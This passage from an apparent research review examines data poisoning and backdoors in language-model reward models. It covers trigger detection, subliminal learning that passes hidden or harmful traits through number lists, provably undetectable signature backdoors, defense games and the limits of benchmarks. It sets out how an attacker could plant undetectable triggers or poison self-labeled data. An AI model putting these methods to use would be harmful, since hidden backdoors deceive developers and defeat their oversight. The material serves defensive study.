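where g(k) measures how well a model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that contain it. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognize that breed much better, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with some sky in it changes little. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

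The detector worked against a variety of standard attacks on image classifiers, but it may work less well for self-labeled reward models. Training on a pair that the reward model already labels correctly changes the model less than training on a pair with a flipped label, so a planted phrase could be a weaker feature than an honest feature of some rare subject. The detector would then remove the honest pairs with that feature and keep the planted ones.

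### Traits with no visible sign in the data

Planted opinions and trigger phrases at least appear in the text, but a language model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists, after removing anything that wasn't a number. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

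The same method passed on a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When asked, language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data.

The effect generally requires the model that writes the data (the teacher) and the model that learns from it (the student) to share a base model. When the base models differed, the trait usually didn't carry over. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified result that helps explain why. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step in which the student imitates the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

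An attacker could often meet this condition, because many reward models start from public base models. The attacker would use a modified copy of the same base model to write answers for the unlabeled pool. However, the students in these experiments learned to imitate text, while most reward models learn which of two answers is better. GRAM's first training stage is closer to the experiments, because it teaches the reward model to predict both answers. It is still unclear whether a hidden trait would then change the model's scores. If it did, the developer couldn't detect the poisoning by reading the answers and would need to know which model wrote them.

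### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The paper proves that the company can hide such a backdoor in two settings.

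In the first setting, the bank can only submit applications and see the results. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the unimportant details form a valid signature for the rest of the application. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application that sets off the backdoor. This method works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). But it doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model itself.

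In the second setting, the bank can examine every weight and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses. The proof covers two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer. For one type, it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of nodes hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

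These assumptions still stood in early December 2026, though lattice problems had an eventful year:

- In August, Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon, posted an algorithm meant to solve lattice problems quickly on a quantum computer. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three other researchers proved within days that it can't work. Simon has since posted a revision, but their result stands.
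- In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice encryption that one of its models had found. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it gives conventional computers no new attack and quantum computers no advantage on less structured lattices. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, so this attack doesn't undermine it.
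- Other AI-generated results point the other way. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, explains that new proofs about a related problem give a little more confidence that lattice problems are hard.

*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also found undisclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though not in the new lattice-based standards. The signature backdoor doesn't depend on any particular scheme, because an attacker can build signatures from any one-way function.

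*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) notes that nobody knows a fast algorithm for planted cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a new encryption scheme on this problem.

The theorems are correct, but they don't show that poisoned data is undetectable. Someone who plants unlabeled pairs doesn't choose the weights or the random numbers, and can't add a signature check to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard, because existing statistical defenses can detect its traces.

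The theorems matter more to a developer who downloads a finished base model or reward model from an untrusted source. Further training may not remove a backdoor in that model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes it. A developer would easily notice this extreme version, because they couldn't teach the model anything new.

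### When defense is possible

A defender may have an easier task if they only have to judge whether one particular input sets off a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function that answers yes or no, and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. One input, drawn at random from that distribution, becomes the trigger.
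3. The attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the normal one on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the given function's outputs, repeats this many times, and finds the new functions' most common output on the suspicious input. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so most of the new functions produce the normal output. If the given function's output differs from the most common one, the input is probably a trigger.

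A developer could try something similar by training several new reward models on samples of the suspect model's judgments. In the proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) examples, where ε is the fraction of inputs that were altered, so it has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered inputs. If a trigger affected one ordinary pair in 10,000, each new reward model could learn from only 2,000 pairs and would make many mistakes of its own. A trigger that affected one pair in a million would allow a much more practical 200,000 pairs. This defense should work best against the rarest triggers, which ordinary tests are least likely to find.

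Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with limited computing power can succeed for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But they also proved that no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include scrambled programs, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that do the same thing.

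An attacker who only plants data can't rewrite or scramble the model, as the attacker in this game can, so the negative result doesn't apply to them directly. But unlike the game's attacker, they can usually choose their own trigger, and Christiano and colleagues show that defense can become impossible if the attacker chooses both the trigger and the original function. Neither result shows how well a developer could detect a backdoor from poisoned data.

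### What benchmarks can and can't reveal

An ordinary benchmark can show that a reward model has become worse overall or on a whole category of prompts. It would detect a clumsy attack, or a change as large as the one self-training made to PairRM's safety score.

A benchmark score is much less likely to reveal a narrow attack than a broad one. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, tests on randomly chosen data miss wrong behavior on rare inputs. If a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt out of 100,000, the chance that any of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts contains it is only about 3%. Even if the benchmark included the one comparison that an attack targeted, the attack would change the score by only 0.03 percentage points. The random choice of prompts alone can shift the score of a model that scores 85 by about 1.3 points either way. Normal scores are therefore weak evidence that a model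 is clean, and Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the agents they poisoned.

Self-training makes scores even harder to interpret, because the developer expects them to change. A run with a few planted pairs could show the same gain as a clean one, so the developer would consider it a success.

Paired tests, in which two answers differ only in a brand name or a phrase, can expose a planted preference, but only if the developer thinks to test for it. Listing the brands and political parties that someone might want to promote is easier than listing every phrase that could serve as a trigger.

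During reinforcement learning, developers can look for other triggers by checking for phrases that become more common in high-scoring answers. A trigger in the reward model can affect the language model only if it appears in the answers being scored, so a successful attack would have to leave some evidence in those answers.
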